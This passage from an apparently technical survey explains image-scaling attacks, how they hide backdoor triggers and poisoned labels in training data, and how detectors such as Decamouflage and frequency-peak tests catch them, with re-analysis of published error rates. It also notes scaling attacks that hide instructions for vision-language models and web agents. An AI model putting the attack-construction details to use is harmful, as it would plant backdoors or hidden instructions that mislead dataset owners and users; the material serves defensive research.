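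In the MorGAN collection, both scores had an error of exactly 50% for both morphing methods. That would happen if every portrait, genuine or morphed, fell on the same side of the threshold. The scores might still rank the morphs as more suspicious, as Yang and colleagues' detector did for an unfamiliar set of adversarial examples. But with the old threshold, the detector would not help a user tell morphs from genuine portraits in this collection.

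The internal features of a quality network give a classifier more information than a single score does, but blur and compression can still cause errors, as *Perceptual Classifiers* found with generated images.

### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

A classifier uses any difference that separates its two training groups, whether or not the difference has anything to do with manipulation. If the genuine photographs come straight from a camera and the edited ones have all been saved again, detecting the second save is enough to do well. Suppose that a detector flags these shares of four groups of images:

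| | Straight from the camera | Saved again |
|---|---:|---:|
| Genuine | 4% | 86% |
| Edited | 7% | 90% |

Comparing only genuine camera files with edited, re-saved files would give a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4%. But when edited and unedited files have the same saving history, editing raises the share flagged by only three or four percentage points, so the detector mostly detects re-saving.

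Resolution can mislead a classifier in the same way if all the generated images are one size and the photographs are another, and so can the camera. Mahdian and Saic explain that many cameras record only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. This creates correlations that tampering can destroy. But cameras differ in how they fill in the colours, so if all the genuine pictures come from one camera model, the classifier could learn to recognize that model.

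Even a detector that correctly identifies processing can lead to false accusations of tampering. Mahdian and Saic point out that people often just rotate, resize, enhance or re-save a picture, so evidence of re-saving is often not enough to show tampering. A newspaper's picture desk may do all of this to every photograph it publishes.

The most direct remedy is to resize and compress the genuine and edited training images over the same range of settings, so that the settings no longer indicate which group an image belongs to. The test set needs the same treatment, with a separate result for each setting. But matched processing can't restore evidence that compression has destroyed. Mahdian and Saic report that JPEG artefacts typically hide the traces of resizing, and that many splicing detectors work well only on images saved at high quality. Korus and Memon (2019), in *Content Authentication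 for Neural Imaging Pipelines*, likewise describe forensic analysis as unreliable after websites shrink and recompress images.

Some methods try to remove the effect of compression instead. Mahdian and Saic describe one by Nataraj and colleagues that adds enough random noise to a JPEG to suppress the periodic pattern left by compression while keeping the one left by resizing. A detector could also estimate an image's compression history, then apply a classifier trained on images with that history, much as Le and colleagues' two-step detector dealt with watermarks. If the estimate were wrong, the detector would use the wrong classifier.

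Comparing parts of the same picture avoids some of the confusion, because an unedited photograph normally comes from one camera and has the same compression history throughout. Hany Farid's method, also in the survey, looks for a part that was once compressed at a lower quality than the rest. This can reveal a pasted figure even after the whole composite has been saved again. It works less well when the figure and background have similar compression histories, or when the finished picture is heavily compressed.

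Korus and Memon optimize the whole process, from capturing a photograph to distributing it, so that forensic analysis still works on the distributed image. This could help with future photographs from cameras that use their method, but an inspector with an ordinary JPEG from an unknown source still has to rely on whatever traces remain.

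## Setting a threshold on one metric: images that change when resized

An image-scaling attack relies on one known operation, resizing, whereas a forger can alter a photograph in many ways. A defender can repeat the resizing and measure its effect, so one metric may be enough to detect the attack if the defender sets its threshold well.

### How an image changes when it shrinks

Most image classifiers accept only one input size, often 224×224 pixels, so software shrinks larger images first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, made a 672×224 picture of a sheep that turned into a wolf when the deep-learning framework Caffe shrank it to 224×224, and the classifier labelled the result "White Wolf". They also misled commercial image services, including those of Microsoft Azure and Baidu, after working out the services' resizing settings by testing.

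The attack works because many resizing methods use only some of the pixels. The simplest, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. Take a row of twelve pixels, all at grey level 100, and a program that keeps the first pixel of every four. An attacker who wants the short row to be 20, 200, 20 has to change only three pixels:

$$20,100,100,100,\;\;200,100,100,100,\;\;20,100,100,100\;\longrightarrow\;20,200,20$$

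If a program shrinks an image fourfold in both directions, changing one pixel in 16 is enough to change what the smaller image shows. At full size, the scattered changes can look like faint noise.

Other methods average several neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived an upper limit on the share of pixels that affect the result. For a method that combines $w$ pixels in each direction and shrinks the image by a factor of $s$, the share is at most $(w/s)^2$. With the widths they found in TensorFlow and OpenCV, two widely used libraries, the limits are:

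| Resizing method | Width $w$ | Shrinking 4 times | Shrinking 8 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 100% | 25% |

An attacker can therefore make the job easier by starting from a larger image.

To choose the new pixel values, the attacker solves an optimization problem. Given a source image $S$ and a hidden target $T$, a program looks for the change $\Delta$ that satisfies

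$$\min_{\Delta}\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathrm{shrink}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The condition means that no pixel of the shrunken image may differ from the target by more than $\epsilon$. Within that limit, the program minimizes the total squared change, so the attack image has the lowest possible MSE from the original.

Some resizing methods prevent the attack. Area resizing averages all the pixels with equal weight, and the Pillow library widens its averaging window as the shrinking factor grows, for every method except nearest-neighbour. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people, who always recognized the hidden picture in those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods but missed most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the shrinking factor exceeded 5. Safe resizing doesn't reveal that someone has tampered with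 a dataset, so anyone checking one still needs a detector.

### Hiding poisoned training images

A standard BadNets training image has a visible trigger and a wrong label, and a person who looks through the data may notice either. Kim and colleagues explain how an image-scaling attack can hide both. The attacker adds black-framed glasses to photographs of Alice and Bob, then disguises these photographs as pictures of a system's administrator. At full size, each picture shows the administrator and is labeled with the administrator's name. When the pictures are shrunk for training, they show Alice and Bob in glasses, still under the administrator's name. The model learns to associate the glasses with the administrator, and later misidentifies anyone who wears them as the administrator.

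In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used image scaling to hide a backdoor trigger, a black square, in CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256×256 pixels. Altering 5% of the training images made the backdoor work almost every time, and hiding the square did not reduce the backdoor's success. Close inspection could still reveal unusual noise where the square was hidden.

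They also tested a poisoning method that leaves the labels correct. It blends a copy of one picture, at 30% opacity, into training images of another class, so that the model assigns that picture to that class. The change was spread over the whole image, and the scaling attack reduced it to noise that was imperceptible even on close inspection.

People are poor at spotting such images. Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, asked 78 people with computing backgrounds why a cat-and-dog classifier was performing badly. All the sample training images contained deliberately conspicuous scaling attacks, but only two people said someone had tampered with the images. After an explanation of the attack, participants marked 57% of the attacked images and 37% of the clean ones as attacked.

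Newer versions of the attack target vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The hidden content can include instructions. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts the image in response to the model's answers and reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model's answers reveal the hidden content in a 64×64 copy but not in the 512×512 image. This criterion doesn't test whether a person would notice anything.

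### Exposing the hidden picture

Kim and colleagues' detector, Decamouflage, combines three tests. The resizing test shrinks the suspect image as the model's software would, enlarges it again and compares the result with the suspect image. In the example above, enlarging 20, 200, 20 gives four pixels of 20, four of 200 and four of 20. The MSE between this row and the attacked one is 5,700, while an untouched row of 100s would give 0. The attacked row's MSE from the clean original is only 1,900. The test gives a larger error because enlarging copies each altered value over its unaltered neighbours.

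The second test applies a minimum filter, which replaces the pixels in each small block with the darkest one. Dark pixels from the hidden picture spread and bright ones disappear. With blocks of two pixels, the MSE between the attacked row and its filtered copy is 1,900. The filter also changes clean photographs more than resizing does. Their average MSE was 1,952 in this test, compared with 219 in the resizing test, so the filter leaves a smaller gap between clean and attacked images.

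The third test checks for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. The program calculates the image's Fourier spectrum, which shows the strength of each spatial frequency, and moves the low frequencies to the centre. It keeps the part within a set radius, converts it to black and white and counts the bright spots. A clean photograph usually has one, and Decamouflage treats two or more as a sign of attack. Ordinary repeating patterns, such as a car's radiator grille, can also produce extra spots. An independent retest found that this count detected attacks no better than chance.

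Decamouflage flags an image if at least two of its three tests do. A high MSE or a low SSIM is suspicious, but the preprint's pseudocode flags scores at or above the threshold for both metrics. With SSIM, that rule would flag a typical clean image at 0.91 and accept an attack at 0.30. The accompanying text gives the opposite rule, which is wrong for MSE. The experiments must have used the right direction for each metric to reach the reported accuracies, but anyone following the pseudocode has to reverse the SSIM comparison.

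Kim and colleagues advise against PSNR because its values for clean and attacked images overlapped heavily. But PSNR is calculated from MSE, so the two metrics can't really differ in this way. An MSE threshold of 1,714.96 is the same as a PSNR threshold of 15.8 dB and flags the same images. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, suspect an integer overflow in the original software. An 8-bit number holds only values from 0 to 255, so a squared difference of 400 would become 144.

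Comparing pixels at the same positions also makes evasion harder. Xiao and colleagues had suggested comparing the histograms of the image and its resized copy. On the blended poisoned images, this method caught 94.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of clean images. Quiring and Rieck then adjusted the hidden picture to make its histogram resemble the visible picture's, which greatly reduced detection. Matching histograms wouldn't by itself defeat MSE or SSIM, because the light and dark areas would still be in different places.

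Similar comparisons work for other files that can display two pictures. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) studies high-dynamic-range (HDR) photographs, which can look different on ordinary and HDR screens. Its detector compares the structure of the two versions, because a direct pixel comparison would treat normal HDR brightening as a mismatch. The detector flagged all 600 attacks and one of 134 camera originals.

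### Thresholds with and without attack examples

Kim and colleagues set thresholds in two ways. In the first, which they call the white-box setting, the defender knows the attack method and can make example attack images. They took 1,000 clean images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and made 1,000 attack images from the same collection. Their program tried thresholds halfway between a clean image's score and an attack image's score, and kept the most accurate one.

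If the clean MSEs were 100, 300 and 900 and the attack MSEs were 2,500, 4,000 and 6,000, this method could choose 1,700. Any threshold between 900 and 2,500 would separate these examples equally well, so the decimals in a fitted value such as 1,714.96 have little meaning. The square root of that value, about 41, is more informative. The resizing test flags an image when its pixels typically differ from those in the resized copy by about 41 grey levels or more.

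The team then applied the same thresholds to 1,000 clean and 1,000 attack images from Caltech 256, a different collection:

| Test and metric | Suspicious values | Threshold | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resizing, MSE | High | 1,714.96 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Resizing, SSIM | Low | 0.61 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Minimum filter, MSE | High | 5,682.79 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | Low | 0.38 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
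| Bright spots in the spectrum | High | 2 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The low error rates are good evidence that the thresholds transfer between these two collections, but not that they work for attacks of a different strength. Hiding a picture at 30% opacity reduces the pixel differences to 30% and the MSE to 9%. An attack that scored 6,000 at full strength would score about 540, well below the threshold and within the normal range for clean images.

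In the black-box setting, the defender has no attack examples and sets the threshold from clean images alone. With 1,000 clean images and a 1% percentile, the threshold flags the ten images with the highest MSEs or the ten with the lowest SSIM scores. This fixes the expected false positive rate, but the defender cannot estimate from clean images how many attacks the detector will miss.

With either metric, the resizing test at the 1% threshold missed no attacks and flagged 1.0% of clean images. Half the test images were clean, so its accuracy was 99.5%. At 2% and 3%, it still missed no attacks, but more false alarms lowered its accuracy to 99.0% and 98.5%. With the minimum filter and SSIM, accuracy at the 1% threshold was 99.2%.

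Kim and colleagues set the threshold using clean images, but they chose the 1st percentile because it gave the best accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires attack images. A defender who has no attack examples should instead decide in advance how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Checking the published figures

Several numbers in the preprint can't be right. It reports that the clean SSIM scores in the resizing test had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.59. SSIM scores lie between −1 and 1, and for scores in that range with a mean of $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed

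$$\sqrt{(1-m)(1+m)}=\sqrt{(0.09)(1.91)}=0.41$$

Even that would require every score to be either −1 or 1. The intended value may have been 0.059.

The preprint reports 99.0% accuracy for the resizing test with SSIM and the fitted threshold. However, its reported error rates, 0.3% for attack images and 0.1% for clean images, imply 99.8% accuracy on equal numbers of each. The precision and recall figures match those error rates only if clean images count as the positives, which contradicts the preprint's definitions.

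The preprint also describes the clean MSEs as normally distributed, with a mean of 218.6 and a standard deviation of 217.6. A normal distribution with those values would put about 16% of the scores below zero, although an MSE can't be negative. This doesn't affect a threshold read directly from the sorted scores, but it does affect one calculated from the mean and standard deviation. Under the normal formula, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean images would be about 726. If the scores followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, that threshold would flag 3.6% of them.

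The clean-only thresholds raise a more serious doubt. Kim and colleagues report results at the 1%, 2% and 3% percentiles for two tests with two metrics each. In all twelve cases, the share of clean images flagged is exactly the chosen percentile. Thresholds set on one collection should not match another so exactly. Even if the collections were alike and the threshold were exact, a 1% threshold would flag exactly 10 of 1,000 new images only about one time in eight. The team most likely calculated the percentiles on the same clean images they used to measure false alarms. If so, these results don't show that a clean-only threshold transfers to a new collection.

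For the majority vote, the preprint reports an accuracy of 99.9% with attack examples and 99.8% without them. In the abstract of the 2021 published version, Kim and colleagues still give 99.9% with attack examples but lower the figure without them to 98.5%, without explaining the change. The lower figure is safer to cite. The tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so neither figure shows how many alarms would be false when attacks are rare.

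In the preprint, the vote with thresholds set from clean images alone missed 0.2% of attacks, although the introduction says 0.3%. Kim and colleagues submitted attack images that Decamouflage had missed to the image services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu and Tencent, which mostly failed to recognize the hidden pictures. They concluded that an attack that evades Decamouflage is likely to fail anyway. That may be true of badly hidden pictures, but each attack image works only for a particular input size and resizing method, and the services may have resized the images differently from the model the attack was made for.

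A defender can set their own threshold by scoring clean images from the intended source, using the model's own resizing software. Kim and colleagues suggest that a user could keep about 1,000 images produced in-house for this purpose. A threshold that flags 1% of them would depend on the ten most extreme scores, so the false positive rate on new images from the same source could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

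## Finding a change confined to a small area

An image-scaling attack can hide a whole picture or only a small backdoor trigger. Quiring and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on both. Some older detectors did much worse on hidden whole pictures than Kim and colleagues had reported, and every metric calculated over the entire image missed nearly all the hidden triggers.

### The test images and the error rates

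The team drew 1,000 pairs of photographs from ImageNet, each with one visible photograph and an unrelated one to hide in it. They varied how far the images had to shrink to reach 224×224 pixels. They attacked nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour resizing in Pillow, for a total of seven setups. They kept only attack images that resembled the visible photograph at full size and the hidden one after shrinking. This left 585 attack images for each setup, and the team added 585 other ImageNet photographs as clean images.

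Half of the images were used to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the clean ones, and the other half were used for testing. One percent of about 292 clean images is only three, so the thresholds were imprecise. On the test images, the average false positive rates ranged from 0% to 1.8%.

The paper mostly reports accuracy and the false positive rate (FPR), both averaged over the seven setups. When the two groups are equally large, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and the share of clean images accepted:

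$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{2},\qquad \mathrm{TPR}=2\times\text{accuracy}-1+\mathrm{FPR}$$

A detector that never flags anything therefore has an accuracy of 50%. The paper reports the accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate for a few combined detectors, so the formula can be checked. One had an accuracy of 92.00% and a false positive rate of 2.00%, from which the formula gives a true positive rate of 86.00%. The paper reports 86.01%.

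### Matching the metric to the comparison image

Quiring and colleagues added a new kind of comparison image. A defender who knows the resizing method also knows which pixels it uses, and those are the pixels an attacker has to alter. A selective median filter replaces only those pixels, each with the median of its neighbours. In the row 20, 100, 100, 100, 200, 100, 100, 100, it would change the 20 and the 200 to 100 and leave the rest unchanged. A selective random filter instead replaces each of them with a randomly chosen neighbour.

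The table gives the results for attacks that hid a whole picture. The last column comes from the formula above.

| Comparison image | Metric | Accuracy | Clean images flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selective median filter | SSIM | 99.80% | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| Selective median filter | PSNR | 94.30% | 1.07% | 89.7% |
| Selective random filter | SSIM | 98.54% | 0.63% | 97.7% |
| Selective random filter | PSNR | 81.52% | 1.17% | 64.2% |
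| Shrunk and enlarged | PSNR or MSE | 98.54% | 0.49% | 97.6% |
| Shrunk and enlarged | SSIM | 76.21% | 1.46% | 53.9% |
| Minimum filter | SSIM | 85.15% | 1.66% | 72.0% |
| Minimum filter | MSE | 64.65% | 1.61% | 30.9% |

SSIM was the better metric with all three filters, but it was much worse than PSNR with the shrunk and enlarged copy. Two simplified images show how this can happen. One is clean gravel with an average grey level of 100, a standard deviation of 30 and no relation between neighbouring pixels. The other is a flat wall of grey level 100 that hides a uniform picture of grey level 40. Suppose that nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks the gravel fourfold and the wall eightfold, so it reads one pixel in 16 from the gravel and one in 64 from the wall. With SSIM calculated in 8×8 windows, the scores are roughly:

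| Comparison image | Metric | Clean gravel | Attacked wall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selective median filter | MSE | 56 | 56 |
| Selective median filter | SSIM | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Shrunk and enlarged | MSE | 1,690 | 3,540 |
| Shrunk and enlarged | SSIM | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The median filter makes small errors in many gravel pixels and removes larger changes from a few wall pixels, and the two MSEs are equal. SSIM separates the images because it divides the difference by the local contrast, and a stray dark pixel on a flat wall has little contrast around it.

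Shrinking and enlarging destroys the gravel's fine grain. SSIM penalizes this loss of pattern heavily, so it ranks the clean gravel as more suspicious than the attacked wall. MSE ranks them correctly, because replacing 100 with 40 almost everywhere is a larger change than rearranging the gravel. Real textures are less random than this gravel, so the contrast between the metrics is usually smaller.

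SSIM performed poorly on the shrunk and enlarged copy, whereas in Kim and colleagues' tests the same combination missed only 0.3% of attacks. The varied image sizes probably account for part of the difference. Shrinking a photograph eightfold removes more detail than shrinking it twofold, whether or not anything is hidden in it, so the clean scores are more spread out.

In the same retest, Kim and colleagues' count of bright spots had an accuracy of exactly 50% and no false alarms, so it flagged nothing. The two teams' software or settings probably differed. Natural bright spots in clean photographs can't explain the result, because they would cause false alarms, not missed attacks.

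Fainter hidden pictures were harder to detect with pixel comparisons. When the attack blended in the hidden picture at 30% opacity, the median filter with SSIM still reached 93.47%, but the shrunk and enlarged copy with PSNR dropped to 60% or less, probably because many of these attacks had MSEs within the range for clean images.

### How an overflow could make MSE and PSNR disagree

PSNR is calculated from MSE, so the two metrics flag the same images at matching thresholds. In the retest, they had the same accuracy and false positive rate on the shrunk and enlarged copy, for both whole pictures and small triggers.

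Quiring and colleagues suspect an integer overflow in Kim and colleagues' software. This would narrow the range of PSNR scores, because squared differences above 255 would wrap around to smaller values. The average of the wrapped values can't exceed 255, so the calculated PSNR could never fall below 24.1 dB. An attack image with a true MSE of 6,000 should score 10.3 dB, while a clean one with an MSE of 219 should score 24.7 dB. With the overflow, both would score above 24 dB, and the scores of attack and clean images could easily overlap. This would explain the earlier finding, but the overflow remains a suspicion. Converting pixel values to floating point before subtracting them avoids the problem.

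### Hiding a small trigger

For the second test, Quiring and colleagues shrank the 585 visible photographs to 224×224 pixels, added a 15×15-pixel black square in the lower left corner, and used a scaling attack to hide the square in the full-size photographs. The square covers 0.45% of the shrunken image.

| Method | Accuracy | Clean images flagged | Triggers caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency strength at predicted peaks | 89.81% | 1.07% | 80.7% |
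| Distance from predicted peaks | 80.98% | 1.17% | 63.1% |
| Targeted patch comparison | 76.38% | 0.93% | 53.7% |
| Patch comparison | 75.72% | 1.71% | 53.2% |
| Selective median filter, SSIM | 50.15% | 0.59% | 0.9% |
| Shrunk and enlarged, PSNR or MSE | 49.68% | 0.83% | 0.2% |
| Shrunk and enlarged, SSIM | 49.51% | 1.12% | 0.1% |

The median filter with SSIM caught nearly every hidden picture but only about one trigger in 110, because averaging over the whole image dilutes a change confined to a small area.

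With PSNR on the shrunk and enlarged copy, the detector flagged a smaller share of triggered images than of clean ones. At these rates, it flagged only two or three clean images in a typical setup, so chance could explain the gap. The team had also selected the triggered photographs, but not the clean ones, for successful attacks, so the groups differed in more than the trigger.

The four methods that worked caught fewer triggers than the paper's introduction suggests. It says that pixel comparisons detected at least three out of four attacks and that the frequency approach had a detection rate of 90%. Those figures are accuracies, which also count clean images correctly accepted. The patch methods caught little more than half of the triggers, and the best frequency method caught about four in five.

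### Comparing patches

The first patch method shrinks the suspect image, which brings out any hidden trigger. It also shrinks a copy repaired with the selective median filter, and this copy should not contain a trigger. It smooths the first small image slightly, because the repair has already smoothed the second. Then it divides both into overlapping patches of 44×44 pixels, spaced 11 pixels apart, and calculates the PSNR between each pair of matching patches.

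The detection score is the average PSNR of the patches minus the lowest. Writing PSNR in terms of MSE shows what this measures:

$$\text{mean PSNR}-\text{minimum PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{largest patch MSE}}{\text{geometric mean of the patch MSEs}}$$

The score therefore depends on how much worse the worst patch is than a typical one. If the errors double everywhere, the score stays the same.

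Suppose the hidden black square sits on a background of grey level 120, and repair and smoothing leave an MSE of 20 in every patch. The square fills 11.6% of a patch that contains it, so it raises that patch's MSE to about 1,690 and gives the image a patch score of about 19 dB. Over the whole image, the square raises the MSE only from 20 to 85. A clean but heavily textured photograph could have an MSE of 85 in every patch. Its whole-image MSE would then match that of the triggered image, but its patch score would be 0.

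Clean photographs with uneven texture can still get high scores. If half the patches show sky with an MSE of 2 and half show gravel with an MSE of 200, the geometric mean is 20 and the score is 10 dB. The threshold has to be high enough to accept most such photographs, so the detector misses fainter triggers.

When an attack hides a whole picture, nearly every patch differs from its repaired copy, so the worst patch no longer stands out. The patch method had an accuracy of 49.95% on those attacks and caught essentially none of them. A defender who expects both small-area and whole-image attacks also needs a whole-image comparison.

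The targeted version works on the full-size image and examines only the pixels that resizing uses. In each 22×22 patch, it calculates how much the repair changed those pixels and takes the 60th percentile of the changes. One odd pixel cannot raise this value much, because about 40% of the examined pixels must have changed at least that much. The detection score is the highest patch value minus the average. This version also detected whole hidden pictures with 96.54% accuracy, probably because a hidden picture differs from the visible one more in some places than in others.

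Quiring and colleagues also tried dividing the shrunk and enlarged copy into patches. Shrinking and enlarging adds too much noise for comparisons between small patches, so they did not pursue this version.

### Looking for peaks in predicted places

The most accurate method for small triggers uses no image quality metric. It relies on the regular spacing of the pixels an attacker has to change. Take a row of twelve pixels in which an attacker lowers every fourth one by 80. For each frequency $k$, counted in cycles per row, a Fourier transform adds up the changes $d_x$ at positions $x$ as waves:

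$$|F(k)|=\left|\sum_{x=0}^{11}d_x\,e^{-2\pi ikx/12}\right|$$

At three cycles per row, all three changes fall at the same point in the wave's cycle and add up to 240. At one or two cycles, they cancel. If the attacker changes only two of the three pixels, as a small trigger might require, the strength at three cycles falls to 160 and the strength at one or two cycles rises to 80. The peak is still at three cycles, but it stands out less.

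In an image, the positions of the peaks follow from the sizes before and after shrinking. If the small image has height $m'$ and width $n'$, and the centre of the full-size image's spectrum is at $(c_m,c_n)$, the peaks appear at

$$(u,v)=(c_m+k_1m',\;c_n+k_2n')$$

for whole numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ up to half the shrinking factor in either direction. An 896×896 image that shrinks to 224×224 would have peaks 224 and 448 positions from the centre. Moving the trigger changes where the waves start but not how strong they are, so the defender doesn't need to know where it is. Some shrinking factors aren't whole numbers and produce extra peaks, but the main ones stay near the predicted positions.

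The better of the two frequency tests averages the strength of the spectrum around the predicted positions and calculates what percentile of the whole spectrum this average reaches, with a high percentile being suspicious. The other test divides the spectrum into sections, one for each predicted peak, and checks whether the strongest point in each section lies suspiciously close to the prediction. This second test was perfect on whole hidden pictures but caught fewer triggers, perhaps because a natural pattern can easily be stronger than a faint peak elsewhere in the same section.

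Predicting where resizing would produce peaks avoids many false alarms, because a radiator grille or other pattern in the scene usually produces peaks elsewhere.

Attackers who knew about the frequency tests could evade them. The main support for the claim that pixel comparisons resist such attackers comes from an argument about how resizing works and from earlier tests of the repair filters.

### Other triggers and resizing methods

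The team repeated the test with a black circle in the upper right corner and a rainbow-coloured square in the lower left. The table gives the average accuracy for each trigger:

| Method | Black square | Black circle | Rainbow square |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency strength at predicted peaks | 89.81% | 93.03% | 78.77% |
| Distance from predicted peaks | 80.98% | 87.79% | 68.36% |
| Targeted patch comparison | 76.38% | 70.55% | 67.89% |
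| Patch comparison | 75.72% | 79.50% | 68.50% |

Three of the four methods detected the circle better than the black square. The circle was larger, at 305 pixels, and when Quiring and colleagues made it smaller, the results became similar to those for the square. They attribute the poor results for the rainbow square to its mixed colours, which produce weaker peaks. At a false positive rate of 1.07%, the best frequency method caught about 59% of the rainbow triggers and 87% of the circles.

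Tuning the detector on one trigger and testing it on another made almost no difference. For the black square, the best frequency method was 89.66% accurate after tuning on circles and 89.76% accurate after tuning on rainbow squares. This is not very surprising, because the threshold comes from clean images alone and the tuning trigger could affect only a few settings, such as the patch size.

The resizing method mattered more. In TensorFlow, the targeted patch comparison was 86.18% accurate for nearest-neighbour resizing but only 61.95% accurate for bicubic. Its accuracy for bicubic in OpenCV was 56.48%, which would mean catching only 14% of triggers at a false positive rate of about 1%. Bicubic resizing uses more pixels, so the filter has to repair more of them and has fewer clean neighbours to work from. The frequency test was more accurate for bicubic resizing (93.52%) than for nearest-neighbour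 (84.81%) in both libraries, because an attacker has to alter more pixels and this produces stronger peaks. A defender should therefore choose the detection method that suits the model's own resizing software.

Combining the two approaches helped only a little. The team flagged an image if either the best frequency test or the targeted patch comparison flagged it. This caught 86.01% of the black squares and flagged 2.00% of clean images, for an accuracy of 92.00%. With a looser threshold that flagged 1.85% of clean images, the frequency test alone reached 91.76%. If the two tests had missed triggers independently, together they would have caught about 91% of them, so some triggers must have been hard for both tests to detect.

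Flagging an image only when a majority of the best three or four methods agreed removed all false alarms in the test, but it caught only 69.67% and 72.70% of the triggers. This could suit someone who has to inspect every flagged image by hand.

### What the missed triggers can do

A few missed images can be enough to plant a backdoor. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Quiring and colleagues found that adding the trigger to 1% of the training images made the backdoor work 68% of the time, and adding it to 10% raised this to 97%. If 5% of the images in a dataset contained hidden triggers, removing every image the best frequency test flags would still leave triggers in about 1% of the remaining images.

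The flags are more useful as a warning about the source of the images. If 50 of 1,000 images contain hidden triggers, the test would flag about 40 of those 50 and 10 clean images. A clean set of the same size would produce only about 11 flags. A defender who sees 50 flags has good reason to reject the whole set, or to shrink the images with a method that prevents the attack.

Checking an image at several sizes has also helped against newer attacks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* reports that such a check cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of the matched clean images.

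The patch and frequency methods work only when a scaling attack has hidden the trigger. If someone stamps a solid black square openly on a photograph, it fills every pixel in its area, so the selective filter would replace black pixels with their black neighbours. The spectrum would also have no peaks from a resizing grid.

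## Screening training images for backdoor triggers

Many triggers don't depend on resizing. An attacker can stamp a patch on a photograph, blend in a second picture, warp the image slightly, shift its colours or generate a different pattern for every image. None of these leaves the regularly spaced pixels that reveal a scaling attack. Papers on such triggers often report a high SSIM, but this doesn't show that a detector would miss them.

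### Three uses of SSIM

An attacker can use SSIM as a limit while designing a trigger. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues shift the colour of every pixel by the same amount. Their program tries many shifts and looks for one that a model learns easily. If the average SSIM between clean and triggered images falls below a limit $\lambda$, the program adds a penalty:

$$e=\max(0,\ \lambda-\mathrm{SSIM})$$

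With an SSIM limit of 0.95, a colour shift that scored 0.92 would incur a penalty of 0.03. PSNR and LPIPS have similar penalties. In *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also use SSIM in their search for a colour trigger, and note that making a trigger harder to see often makes it less effective. An SSIM limit is lenient on colour triggers because most versions of SSIM ignore colour.

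Researchers report SSIM as a measure of how invisible a finished trigger is. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024) also treats similarity to the original image as protection from automated detection.

A detector can also take SSIM as an input. The defender normally lacks the original, so the detector has to compare the image with a substitute and can't reproduce the score in the paper. A dataset owner who kept the originals doesn't need SSIM, because any difference between the files shows that someone changed them.

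Even a very high SSIM doesn't show that a trigger is undetectable. SSIM compares one image with its original, while a model learns a trigger because it recurs in many images. Suppose that one clean photograph in 1,000 has nine pure white pixels in its bottom right corner. If a class has 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones with a white 3×3 patch in that corner, a program that counted such corners would find about 505 instead of 5. The program wouldn't need the original images, but its author would have to guess which pattern to count.

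A low SSIM doesn't make a trigger easy to detect either, since a photograph with a strong colour filter can still look ordinary.

### Reported values for common triggers

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured SSIM for attacks on six datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German road signs and three collections of digits. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) measured it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The first column of figures below gives Liu and colleagues' averages, and the other two columns come from Abad and colleagues.

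| Trigger | Six datasets | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.953 | 0.942 | 0.937 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.983 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Blended cartoon | 0.898 | 0.495 | 0.751 |
| Instagram-style filter | 0.722 | | |
| Pattern generated for each image (Input-Aware) | | 0.014 | 0.029 |

Both teams blended in a picture of Hello Kitty, but the scores range from 0.495 to 0.898. The content of the two pictures could account for a good deal of this. At a blending strength of 20%, which Abad and colleagues used, a flat part of the cartoon multiplies the photograph's contrast by 0.8. The pattern stays the same, so apart from the constants, the contrast and pattern terms come to

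$$\frac{2(0.8)}{1+0.8^2}=0.976$$

If a black-and-white edge in the cartoon falls on clear sky instead, it adds a step of 51 grey levels to a flat window. With half the window on each side of the edge, the step adds a variance of 650, and the terms come to 58.5/(650 + 58.5), or 0.08. The same trigger can therefore score high on gravel and low on sky.

The near-zero score for Input-Aware means that the triggered image shares almost no structure with the original. This score comes from one team's version of the attack, in which a neural network generates the trigger and is trained together with the classifier. It doesn't apply to every trigger that varies by image.

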